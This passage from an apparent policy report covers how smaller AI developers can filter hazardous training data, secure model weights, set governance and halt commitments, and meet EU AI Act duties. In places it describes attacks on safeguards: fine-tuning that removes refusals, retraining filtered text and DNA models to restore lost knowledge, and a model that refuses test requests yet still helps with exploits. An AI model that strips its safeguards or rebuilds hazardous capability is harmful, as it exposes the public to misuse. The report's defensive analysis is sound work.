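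The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strictly filtered one 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's. The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, over ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

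A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's training runs, but a developer that is training a model anyway would pay extra only for the filter. The filter used 0.83 percent as much computing power as one training run. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. If Larkfield trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the same filter would add about 0.03 percent to the computing power used for training.

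The filter also needs examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had a collection of about 24,000 papers from an earlier project, whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on the data and the test questions. A small developer can apply for the same collection, but for another subject it might have to pay experts to build one. The word search also flags a lot of harmless biology. In one of the researchers' tests, more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous, and the proportion would be higher in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are rare. A coding company may find that acceptable, but a company that sells models to hospitals would want the second stage.

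Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a hazardous document that someone gives it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could read them without a model. This reduces the concern somewhat, though a capable model might explain the documents to someone who couldn't follow them alone.

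The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works for the models that companies sell, because it used small base models and tested them only on factual questions. Filtering seems to work well for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has worked less well against tendencies such as toxic language, and it may work poorly against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained a capable attacker after Moonshot cut its hacking data.

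### Attacking a copy first, and holding the weights back

Users will modify an open-weight model, so the developer should test a modified version. It should make a copy, train away the refusals, train the copy further on the dangerous subject, give it documents and tools, and then run the dangerous-capability evaluations on it. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues shows that the computing can be inexpensive for a small model, though it will cost more for a large one. The developer also needs someone who knows how to do this work, and it must protect the modified copy at least as well as the original.

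If the copy reaches a danger level, the developer can keep the weights private and serve the model itself, publish a smaller model, or wait while it tests further. These options take little engineering work, but they reduce sales because many customers choose open models so that no supplier can cut them off.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, which had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026, faced this choice in October. On the 6th it opened a preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on its own service. Mistral called it one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. Large 4 solved 93 percent of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench. On a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, it scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, partly because leading closed models refuse the task.

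Mistral planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Until then, it said, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". A mid-sized company can manage this kind of staged access, and testing with loosened restrictions is the right approach because the model will have no restrictions once its weights are public.

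But Mistral kept training the model while the partners were testing it. Mistral says three more weeks of reinforcement learning brought "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 percent. Unless the partners received updated versions, they spent much of October testing a weaker model than the one Mistral published on the 29th. The preview lasted 17 working days, fewer than the 20 the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, though Mistral may have started its own tests earlier.

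The safety figure that Mistral published with Large 4's weights was a refusal rate. The model refused an average of 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, the highest rate that Mistral measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94 percent on the same chart, yet The Decoder reported that its safeguards didn't block work on exploits. A model can evidently refuse nearly all of these test requests and still help an attacker. Mistral's figure also describes the model as shipped, before anyone has trained the refusals away. Mistral didn't publish with it a refusal rate for a modified copy or any findings from the partners' tests.

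Outsiders have confirmed parts of the capability claim. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that independent tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis supported Mistral's cybersecurity claims, but that the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws. The security company Orange Cyberdefense planned to test the model in depth, but those tests would come after the weights were public. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, according to Nolan. Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open models scoring 56 and 57 percent on Artificial Analysis's index, against 51 percent for Large 4. Mistral could cite those scores to argue that its release added little risk.

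Mistral argues for publishing its model because defenders need one that won't refuse their work and that nobody can take away. Both needs are real, since Hugging Face ran into refusals in July, and a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June. Mistral could have met much of the demand by giving copies only to vetted defenders, but such copies can leak. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model in January 2024, a case that RAND (2024) cites in its report on protecting weights.

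The release would have been easier to defend if Mistral had stopped training, asked a team to turn a copy of the final version into an attacker's tool, and published the results. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of its own advanced processors, so it has the computing power to do this.

### Models of proteins and DNA

Some small developers train models on biological sequences instead of text. A scientist enters part of a protein or a stretch of DNA, and the model completes it or predicts the effect of a change. These models don't hold a conversation in which they could refuse a request, and a filter would have to recognise dangerous sequences that may not resemble any on record. Many of these developers publish their weights so that other scientists can use them. In two of the best-known models, the main safeguard was to leave some data out of training.

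In 2024, the American startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version had 98 billion parameters. The company published the weights of only a small version, with 1.4 billion parameters, which it trained without viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and its partners published Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. They excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes plants, animals and people. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), who built Evo 2, found that it did poorly on those viruses, as intended.

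Later work partly closed the gap in Evo 2's knowledge. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and slightly able to pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on that task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and that some useful signals were already present in the filtered model.

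The results weaken the case for relying only on leaving data out of training, though a score of 0.6 is far from designing a virus, and anyone who had a design would still need a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that attackers would struggle to collect good material for retraining a text model. But attackers retraining a biological model can find many viral genomes in public databases, which hold them because scientists need them to track diseases and make vaccines.

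A small biological developer should still leave the data out, because this costs little and stops casual misuse. Before publishing, it should also retrain a copy on the missing data and measure how much capability the copy regains. If the copy regains too much, the developer can keep the stronger model on its own servers and give access to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### Protecting the weights that a developer keeps

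A developer that doesn't publish its weights has to protect them from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
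| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Specialised hardware for every outside connection, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

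RAND's lists of measures give a good idea of which security level suits a small company, though RAND doesn't specify one. A commercial cloud supplies much of SL1 and part of SL2, including guarded data centres and tools for encryption, key management and access logging. RAND advises companies at the lowest level to rely on such products, because a home-made system is more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to remove old ones.

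A company that uses the cloud still has to take its own precautions. The guards at the data centre can't stop an attacker who has stolen an engineer's password if the company doesn't require a second proof of identity. To reach SL2, Larkfield would have to keep every copy of the weights in a few monitored places, update its software promptly, pay outsiders to attack its systems, and have someone qualified available at all times. It could hire a security firm for the last two. SL2 is a realistic goal for a company that can afford to train a model, but it doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

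SL3 is much harder because it requires staff who have dealt with state-backed hackers, well-funded outside testers with access to the company's designs and code, and two independent layers of security. Being small makes it easier to limit access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, and Larkfield has only 40 employees. But SL3 also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and in a small company the same two engineers may run everything.

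Even the largest labs may not be far ahead. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, since the labs don't publish their levels. A startup that claimed SL4 would be claiming better security than most of the richest companies in the field. No one could achieve SL5 when RAND wrote, and in 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was still in its first revision.

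Securing the weights also leaves a company's methods unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a rival can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. This matters for a company like Magic, which has found a much cheaper way to train models. A thief who learned the method could cheaply train a similar model without the safeguards.

METR's template commits any developer that copies it to a high level of security. It requires protection against most cybercrime organisations or insiders (roughly SL3) for a model that reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and against the top-priority operations of states (SL5) for a model that can automate AI research. The developer must have this security before it builds such a model. If, within four weeks of starting an evaluation, it can't confirm that its security matches the model's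 abilities, it must halt further frontier development.

For a small company, these clauses are mainly a promise to stop, which it can keep without a large security team. Larkfield could say that it maintains SL2, that an outside firm checks this, and that it won't train a model likely to need SL3 until the same firm confirms it has reached that level.

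## Who decides, and whether the promise survives commercial pressure

Larkfield's promise not to train a model until its security is good enough depends on the people who would have to refuse to go ahead. In a company of 40, they might be the chief executive, who needs the new model to raise money, and the head of research, who has spent six months preparing to train it. Governance means the arrangements that make it hard for them to decide, privately and under pressure, that the promise doesn't apply this time.

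Governance is also the area where most frameworks fall furthest short of the best existing provisions. Stelling and colleagues found a median governance score of 20 percent, while a company that adopted the best existing provision on each point would score 75 percent. The gap is 55 points, compared with 22 for analysing and evaluating risks. They suggest that AI companies could copy how banks, airlines and nuclear plants long ago learned to divide the work among boards, risk officers and auditors, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a small developer can catch up on governance without a scientific breakthrough, though it may struggle to staff roles that banks fill with whole departments.

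### The jobs, and who can do them

Someone has to manage the risk and answer for the result, and someone else has to be able to challenge that person's decisions. The company also needs someone to check whether it did what it promised, and a safe way for staff to report breaches.

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence", a structure that the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies to model developers. The first line is the research team, whose head reports to the chief executive. The second is risk management, which can include the legal, security and technical safety teams, and the third is internal audit. The heads of the second and third lines report to the board. A small company can't staff all of this, but it can copy the reporting lines at no cost. If a safety lead can reach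 the board only through the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule a warning without the board hearing of it.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) deals with the same problem in Commitment 8, which is for signatories with systemic-risk models. They commit to defining who is responsible for managing risk at every level of the company, giving those people appropriate resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. The detailed measure divides the work into four responsibilities, which the Future of Life Institute has summarised:

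- Oversight of the whole process goes to a committee of the board or to one or more other independent bodies.
- Ownership means managing the risk itself.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one member of the company's management body, whose work includes risk assessments.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the process is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

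The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on this division of responsibilities because it most needs clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each part of the commitment, with a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities. Its legal analysis considers the principles of proportionality (EU rules shouldn't demand more than their purpose requires) and *effet utile* (courts should interpret a rule so that it works in practice).

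For a small company, those two principles conflict. Proportionality is a reason to let one person hold two posts, or an outsider do a job part-time. But if the same person owned the risk and also gave the assurance, the board would learn nothing from it. A sensible reading would let a small company shrink a job or hire someone from outside to do it, but not leave it undone.

Larkfield's models are below the systemic-risk threshold, so Commitment 8 doesn't apply to them, but the four responsibilities are still a useful pattern. This is one way to fill them, along with the job of receiving reports from staff:

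| Job | Company of 40 | Company of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research | Heads of research and product, each for named risks |
| Support and monitoring | Safety lead with direct access to the board | Small safety team under an executive who runs neither research nor product |
| Oversight | One outside director | Board committee with a majority of outside directors |
| Assurance | Outside reviewer, ten days a year | Someone from finance or legal every quarter, and an outside audit every year |
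| Receiving reports of breaches | The outside director | Anonymous channel, with an outside director for complaints about executives |

The smaller company needs two outsiders but no new department. At an assumed $1,500 a day, its reviewer would cost $15,000 a year. The reviewer could check whether the tests ran on time, whether the model had the promised number of attempts, and who approved the release. The reviewer couldn't judge whether the tests were any good, so a company that followed a bad rule could still pass. Anthropic accepted a similar limit when it committed to outside reviews about once a year, which cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

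METR's template describes the safety lead's job in more detail. The developer names one person with primary responsibility for making sure the evaluations happen, testers make a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do, and safeguards keep up with the model's abilities. In a startup, this person probably owns share options, so a delayed launch costs them money too. Larkfield can at least avoid tying the safety lead's bonus to release dates, and it can pay the outside director and the reviewer a fixed fee.

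It is hard to report a breach anonymously in a small company. METR's template and the frameworks of Anthropic and G42 all let staff report anonymously, but if only three people at Larkfield run the safety tests, the chief executive will easily guess which of them complained about the tests. A promise not to retaliate and someone outside the company to report to would protect them much more than anonymity. Anthropic's framework also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and any startup could make the same promise for free.

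### What smaller developers promised about governance

G42 scored 38 percent for governance in Stelling and colleagues' study, second only to Anthropic's 49. Naver scored 18, Magic 10 and Cohere 7. Money doesn't explain the differences, because Google DeepMind (12 percent), Meta (15) and xAI (16) all scored below Naver. The number of safety staff doesn't determine whether a company publishes a framework either. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety, yet it had no published framework.

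G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them builds or sells models, so they are well placed to object to a release. The board receives detailed evaluation results at least every six months. G42 also promised annual external audits of its compliance with the framework. SaferAI helped write that framework, which is a reason to discount the high marks somewhat, but the named committee and yearly audit are specific enough for readers to judge for themselves.

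A committee like G42's takes a few hours of managers' time a month, but a company of 40 people may have none of those four officers. It could put the safety lead, the finance director and an outside adviser on the committee instead, as long as the people who want to ship the model can't outvote them.

Naver's 2024 framework gave the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. It scored 90 percent for board oversight, the same as OpenAI, but only 10 percent for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Without a well-defined reporting process, the board would have depended on what managers chose to tell it. Giving the board the final decision costs nothing, but it adds little protection in a startup whose directors are the founders and their investors, who all want the launch. The board offers more protection if it includes an independent director from outside that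 group.

At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. This is the cheapest arrangement, and it makes clear who is responsible. But a chief scientist usually leads the work on the models, and the arrangement gives no one else the job of challenging the decision. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 25 percent for having an executive risk officer, 10 percent for its rules on how to reach a release decision, and nothing for reporting to the board.

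A small company could borrow the provisions that Stelling and colleagues marked highest. The costs in the last column are rough judgements for a company of Larkfield's size.

| Provision | Highest score | Who received it | What a small company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding on a release | 75% | G42, Anthropic and four others | A few days of writing |
| Management risk committee | 90% | G42 | Managers' time |
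| Executive responsible for risk | 75% | Anthropic | Part of one person's job |
| Safe reporting for staff | 90% | G42 and Anthropic | A policy and an outside contact |
| Board-level oversight | 90% | Naver and OpenAI | An independent director |
| External audit | 90% | G42 | A paid outsider |
| Internal audit | 50% | Microsoft | Someone who took no part in the work |

A smaller developer has or shares the top score in five of the seven rows. Every company, large or small, scored zero on promising to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. That promise costs no money, though it could embarrass a company.

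### What makes a promise to halt believable

Governance matters most when a company should halt development. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they promised to halt if safeguards were inadequate. No company got more than 50 percent, and all four smaller developers got 25 or less. Magic scored low because it promised to halt if its evaluations weren't ready, not if its safeguards were inadequate. In most frameworks, phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave the decision on pausing to the company's executives.

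A small company has good reason to want that freedom. Suppose Larkfield has $12 million in the bank, spends $1.6 million a month and earns $0.6 million, so its money will last a year. (These figures are invented.) In three months it plans to release a new model that should bring in another $0.8 million a month. By then it will have $9 million left and will be losing only $0.2 million a month, so its money will last almost four more years. If a bad test result delays the release by six months, Larkfield will have $3 million left on release day, enough for 15 months. If the delay is nine months, it will have nothing left by release day. One of the largest labs might lose far more money from the same delay, but it would probably survive because it has other products and investors.

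Anyone who knew Larkfield's accounts would doubt a promise to halt for as long as necessary. The company can make that promise more believable by making a halt less financially damaging. Under METR's template, a halt covers only frontier development, meaning work that improves the general capabilities of the model concerned or of models at least as capable. Larkfield could keep selling an older model it had already cleared. If a halt ended those sales too, the $9 million would last less than six months instead of nine.

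The template also requires regular forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold, which the responsible team shares with the chief executive and staff. A company that expects to reach a threshold can raise money early or set some aside. Larkfield might promise to hold enough cash to cover six months of losses before it starts any training run forecast to bring a model near a threshold. An outside accountant could verify the reserve, which makes this promise easier to believe than a general statement of resolve.

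Setting criteria in advance reduces the room for argument when the company has to decide about a release. If Larkfield writes down that it will not release a model that completes a particular simulated attack, a manager who wants to release one anyway has to break a rule rather than just interpret it. The company should also write down what would end the halt, such as a successful repeat of a failed safeguard test. Otherwise it will be deciding what counts as safe enough while it is running out of money. But nobody can foresee every danger, so a company could pass all its written tests and still have good reason to stop.

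Someone therefore has to be able to stop the work on judgement alone, and readers should know who that is. Google DeepMind's framework became less clear about this. An earlier version named three internal councils, but the September 2025 version replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's framework was clearer. It assigned all final decisions to the company's leadership, which could act without its safety advisers, and allowed the board to reverse those decisions. At Larkfield, the safety lead could have the power to stop a release for 30 days, after which only the board could lift the stop, with its reasons in writing. This would give the safety lead time to make the case and prevent the chief executive from lifting the stop alone.

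Requiring a third party's consent goes further. Under METR's template, the developer can't scale up a leading model until both an internal committee and an outside organisation have approved its safety case. If either withholds approval, development stops at the last limit they approved, without anyone having to order a halt. Under most other promises to halt, development continues unless someone inside the company takes the unpopular step of stopping it.

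But the developer chooses and pays the outside organisation, and could replace it with a more lenient one. Larkfield could make this harder by naming the reviewer in its framework, appointing it for a fixed term, and promising to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and a slow review could use up a month of Larkfield's money even if it finds no problem. The contract should set a deadline and name a substitute. It should not treat silence as approval, because then a model could be approved without anyone reviewing it.

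Limited release is a compromise between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. Suppose Larkfield releases the new model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and earns half of the extra income it expected. It would then lose $0.6 million a month instead of $1 million, and its $9 million would last 15 months instead of nine. That makes the promise to restrict the model easier to keep than a promise to earn nothing from it. This works when the danger comes from members of the public misusing the model. It doesn't work if thieves could steal the weights, if the model itself behaves dangerously during ordinary work, or if Larkfield's business depends on publishing weights. Larkfield may also keep adding customers to increase sales, so the framework should cap their number and say what evidence would justify raising the cap.

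### Whether small companies can bind themselves more easily

In some ways a small company can more easily bind itself to its safety commitments. A few founders may control the votes, so they can write a commitment to halt into the company's articles or its agreement with investors without persuading thousands of shareholders. It has fewer products whose managers will object. In an office of 40 people, everyone can know what the company promised. METR's template uses this by having the responsible team notify the whole organisation and the outside auditor when a model crosses a threshold.

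A company behind the frontier also lacks the best excuse for continuing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a cautious leader who stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. If Larkfield stops, the same companies will still lead. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Companies of that size can negotiate a pause with one another. Nobody would slow down in exchange for Larkfield doing the same, so a small developer's pledge to halt is worth something only if it is unconditional.

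A safety promise is easy to make when it is unlikely to matter. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the leading five had written the best provision on 16 of their 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that the leaders could learn from these companies. The other is that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they publish, so they can make ambitious promises more easily. A company two years from a danger threshold gives up nothing today by promising to stop there. When it gets close, it will probably have new investors, larger debts and a model that customers are waiting for.

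Founders who can adopt a safety rule in an afternoon can repeal it just as quickly. Reporters and hundreds of employees would notice a repeal at a large lab, but outsiders may see little of what happens at a smaller company. For example, there is no public record of whether Magic has finished the evaluations it promised or halted development.

The reply is convincing against a policy that the founders can change by themselves, but weaker against one that requires someone else's agreement to change. If Larkfield's investors have signed an agreement that only the outside director can waive the halt, the founders have given up real power while it was still easy to do so. A small company should therefore make its strictest commitments early, before it needs the money that would tempt it to break them, and put them in a document that it can't change without someone else's signature. New investors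 may refuse those terms, which would at least visibly test the founders' commitment.

### When the company is sold, changes course or fails

A pledge can also lapse without anyone breaking it. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. The company still existed, but many of the people who could have carried out the promise had already left. Microsoft had signed the commitments itself and later published a framework, so those employees may well have ended up under some safety policy, but Inflection's signature did not oblige Microsoft to provide one.

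01.AI, a Chinese startup that signed later, changed its business instead. In January 2025, a month before its framework was due, its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would no longer pursue the largest models. A company that stops training such models can reasonably say that it has no frontier model to evaluate. But people can still download the weights of 01.AI's earlier models, so the company still has a duty to warn users if someone finds a flaw in one. A framework should state which duties continue after training stops, such as guarding any unpublished weights and answering reports of misuse.

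Whether a voluntary safety framework survives a sale depends on what the buyer buys. If it buys the company's shares, the company and its published policy remain in place, though the new owner can usually rewrite the policy. If it buys only the assets, such as the weights and the code, it generally takes on only the obligations it accepts in the contract or that the law attaches to the assets, and these may not include the framework.

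Insolvency adds another difficulty, because whoever runs a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and weights that were too dangerous to release may be among its most valuable assets. The safety staff may have left by then, and the highest bidder may have no safeguards.

Character.AI, a company that ran AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company said that user data would move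 to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI had not signed the Seoul commitments, so the case doesn't test a safety framework. It does show that the terms of a sale can exclude particular assets and that officials are ready to defend users' privacy. It is less clear who would go to court to defend a safety promise, such as a commitment to repeat a biology evaluation every six months.

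A small developer can prepare for this while it still has money and staff. Its contracts with investors and lenders can require any buyer of the weights to adopt the framework or publish a replacement before taking possession. A failing company may want to waive this term to get a better price, so the outside director or the reviewer should have to consent to the waiver. The developer can also reduce what there is to sell. Larkfield's most dangerous asset might be the copy of its model that testers trained to behave as an attacker would want. Larkfield should delete that copy once the tests are over and it has saved the results, because creditors may have a say in any deletion after a bankruptcy filing.

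## Which developers the EU AI Act covers, and the basic duties

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whatever voluntary commitments the company has made. But only developers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce severe risks. Other developers, including many smaller ones, mainly have to document their general-purpose models and meet copyright requirements.

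### How the Act sorts models

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition has no numerical threshold a startup could check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one for training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or produce images or video from text.

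The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of its smaller examples were research models from academics and nonprofits, which it didn't consider typical of the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

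The compute threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, nor is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A model below the threshold can, exceptionally, count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

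Systemic-risk models are those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Reach is another criterion, and the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

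Whether the Act covers a developer does not depend on its staff numbers, turnover or location. Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42 are based outside the EU, but each is covered if it offers a general-purpose model there in the course of business, whether through an app, a cloud service or a download, even a free one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Commission's example is a model used in internal processes that are essential to a service for other people. A developer can avoid being covered by clearly ruling out any use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the "provider", the Act's term for the party that must meet the duties.

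### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts the usual rule of about six operations per parameter for each training token. Two of the six run the token through the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^22 | Just below the general-purpose line |
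| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| 49 billion active parameters, 34 trillion tokens | 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the systemic-risk line |

The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but its general method is to count the operations performed in training. Only the active parameters should therefore go into the formula. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, using that total would make the estimate about twenty times too high.

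The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model would stay well below 10^25 even if its estimate were 30 percent too low. The smallest model could exceed 10^23, because an error of that size would put it at about 1.1 × 10^23. Its developer should also consider what the model can do, since a capable chatbot may count as general-purpose whether it is above or below 10^23.

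A developer can instead multiply the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One Commission example uses Nvidia's H100 processor, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, reaching 10^23 operations takes about 56,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $225,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. Reaching 10^25 takes about 5.6 million processor-hours and would cost about $22 million. Almost any company that trains its own language models can afford to cross the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and a well-funded startup that counts as an SME could afford to cross the 10^25 threshold.

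When developers total their computing for the 10^25 threshold, they have to count the main training run, later training, and the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded samples. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one is trained to imitate (distillation).

The Commission counts all training after the main run toward the same model's total compute, so a model can pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP after release. Larkfield, the invented company, plans a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it later used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning to improve that model, the model would become a systemic-risk model.

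### Contesting the presumption

A developer has to estimate its compute before the main run starts. If it expects to pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training begins. If Larkfield decided to follow its planned run with one three times larger, at 1.8 × 10^25, it would have to notify the Commission once it had settled on that plan. In the notice, the company gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

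The developer can argue in the same notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, which usually means using actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they address.

The developer owes the full duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it first sends the developer a draft decision to respond to. If the Commission has designated a model on its own assessment, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a review and must give new reasons.

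A company whose models trail the frontier can plausibly argue for release from the duties, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores well below the best models could qualify, although the company would have to prepare to meet the duties in case its argument fails.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

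Many small companies take another developer's open-weight model and train it further. In the Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

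Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. One third of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, a fairly large set of company documents, takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of that. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company can just compare token counts. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

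If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. The lower limit can be much stricter than the normal rule. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it allows only about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company that trained the model on 200 billion tokens of legal text would be a provider under this fallback but not under the normal rule. The company should look up the original parameter and token counts, which are enough for an estimate, and record where it found them.

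A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified one. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to make a company a provider, but expects more in future.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that a few hundred training steps, which use far less than a third of the original compute, can undo a model's refusals. A company that looked only at its compute would conclude that it had no duties, but the rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

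### What every provider has to do

Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains in plain terms:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, testing, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties.
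- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright owners' refusals to let others use their work for training.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template that the Commission issued in July 2025.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it puts the model on the market.

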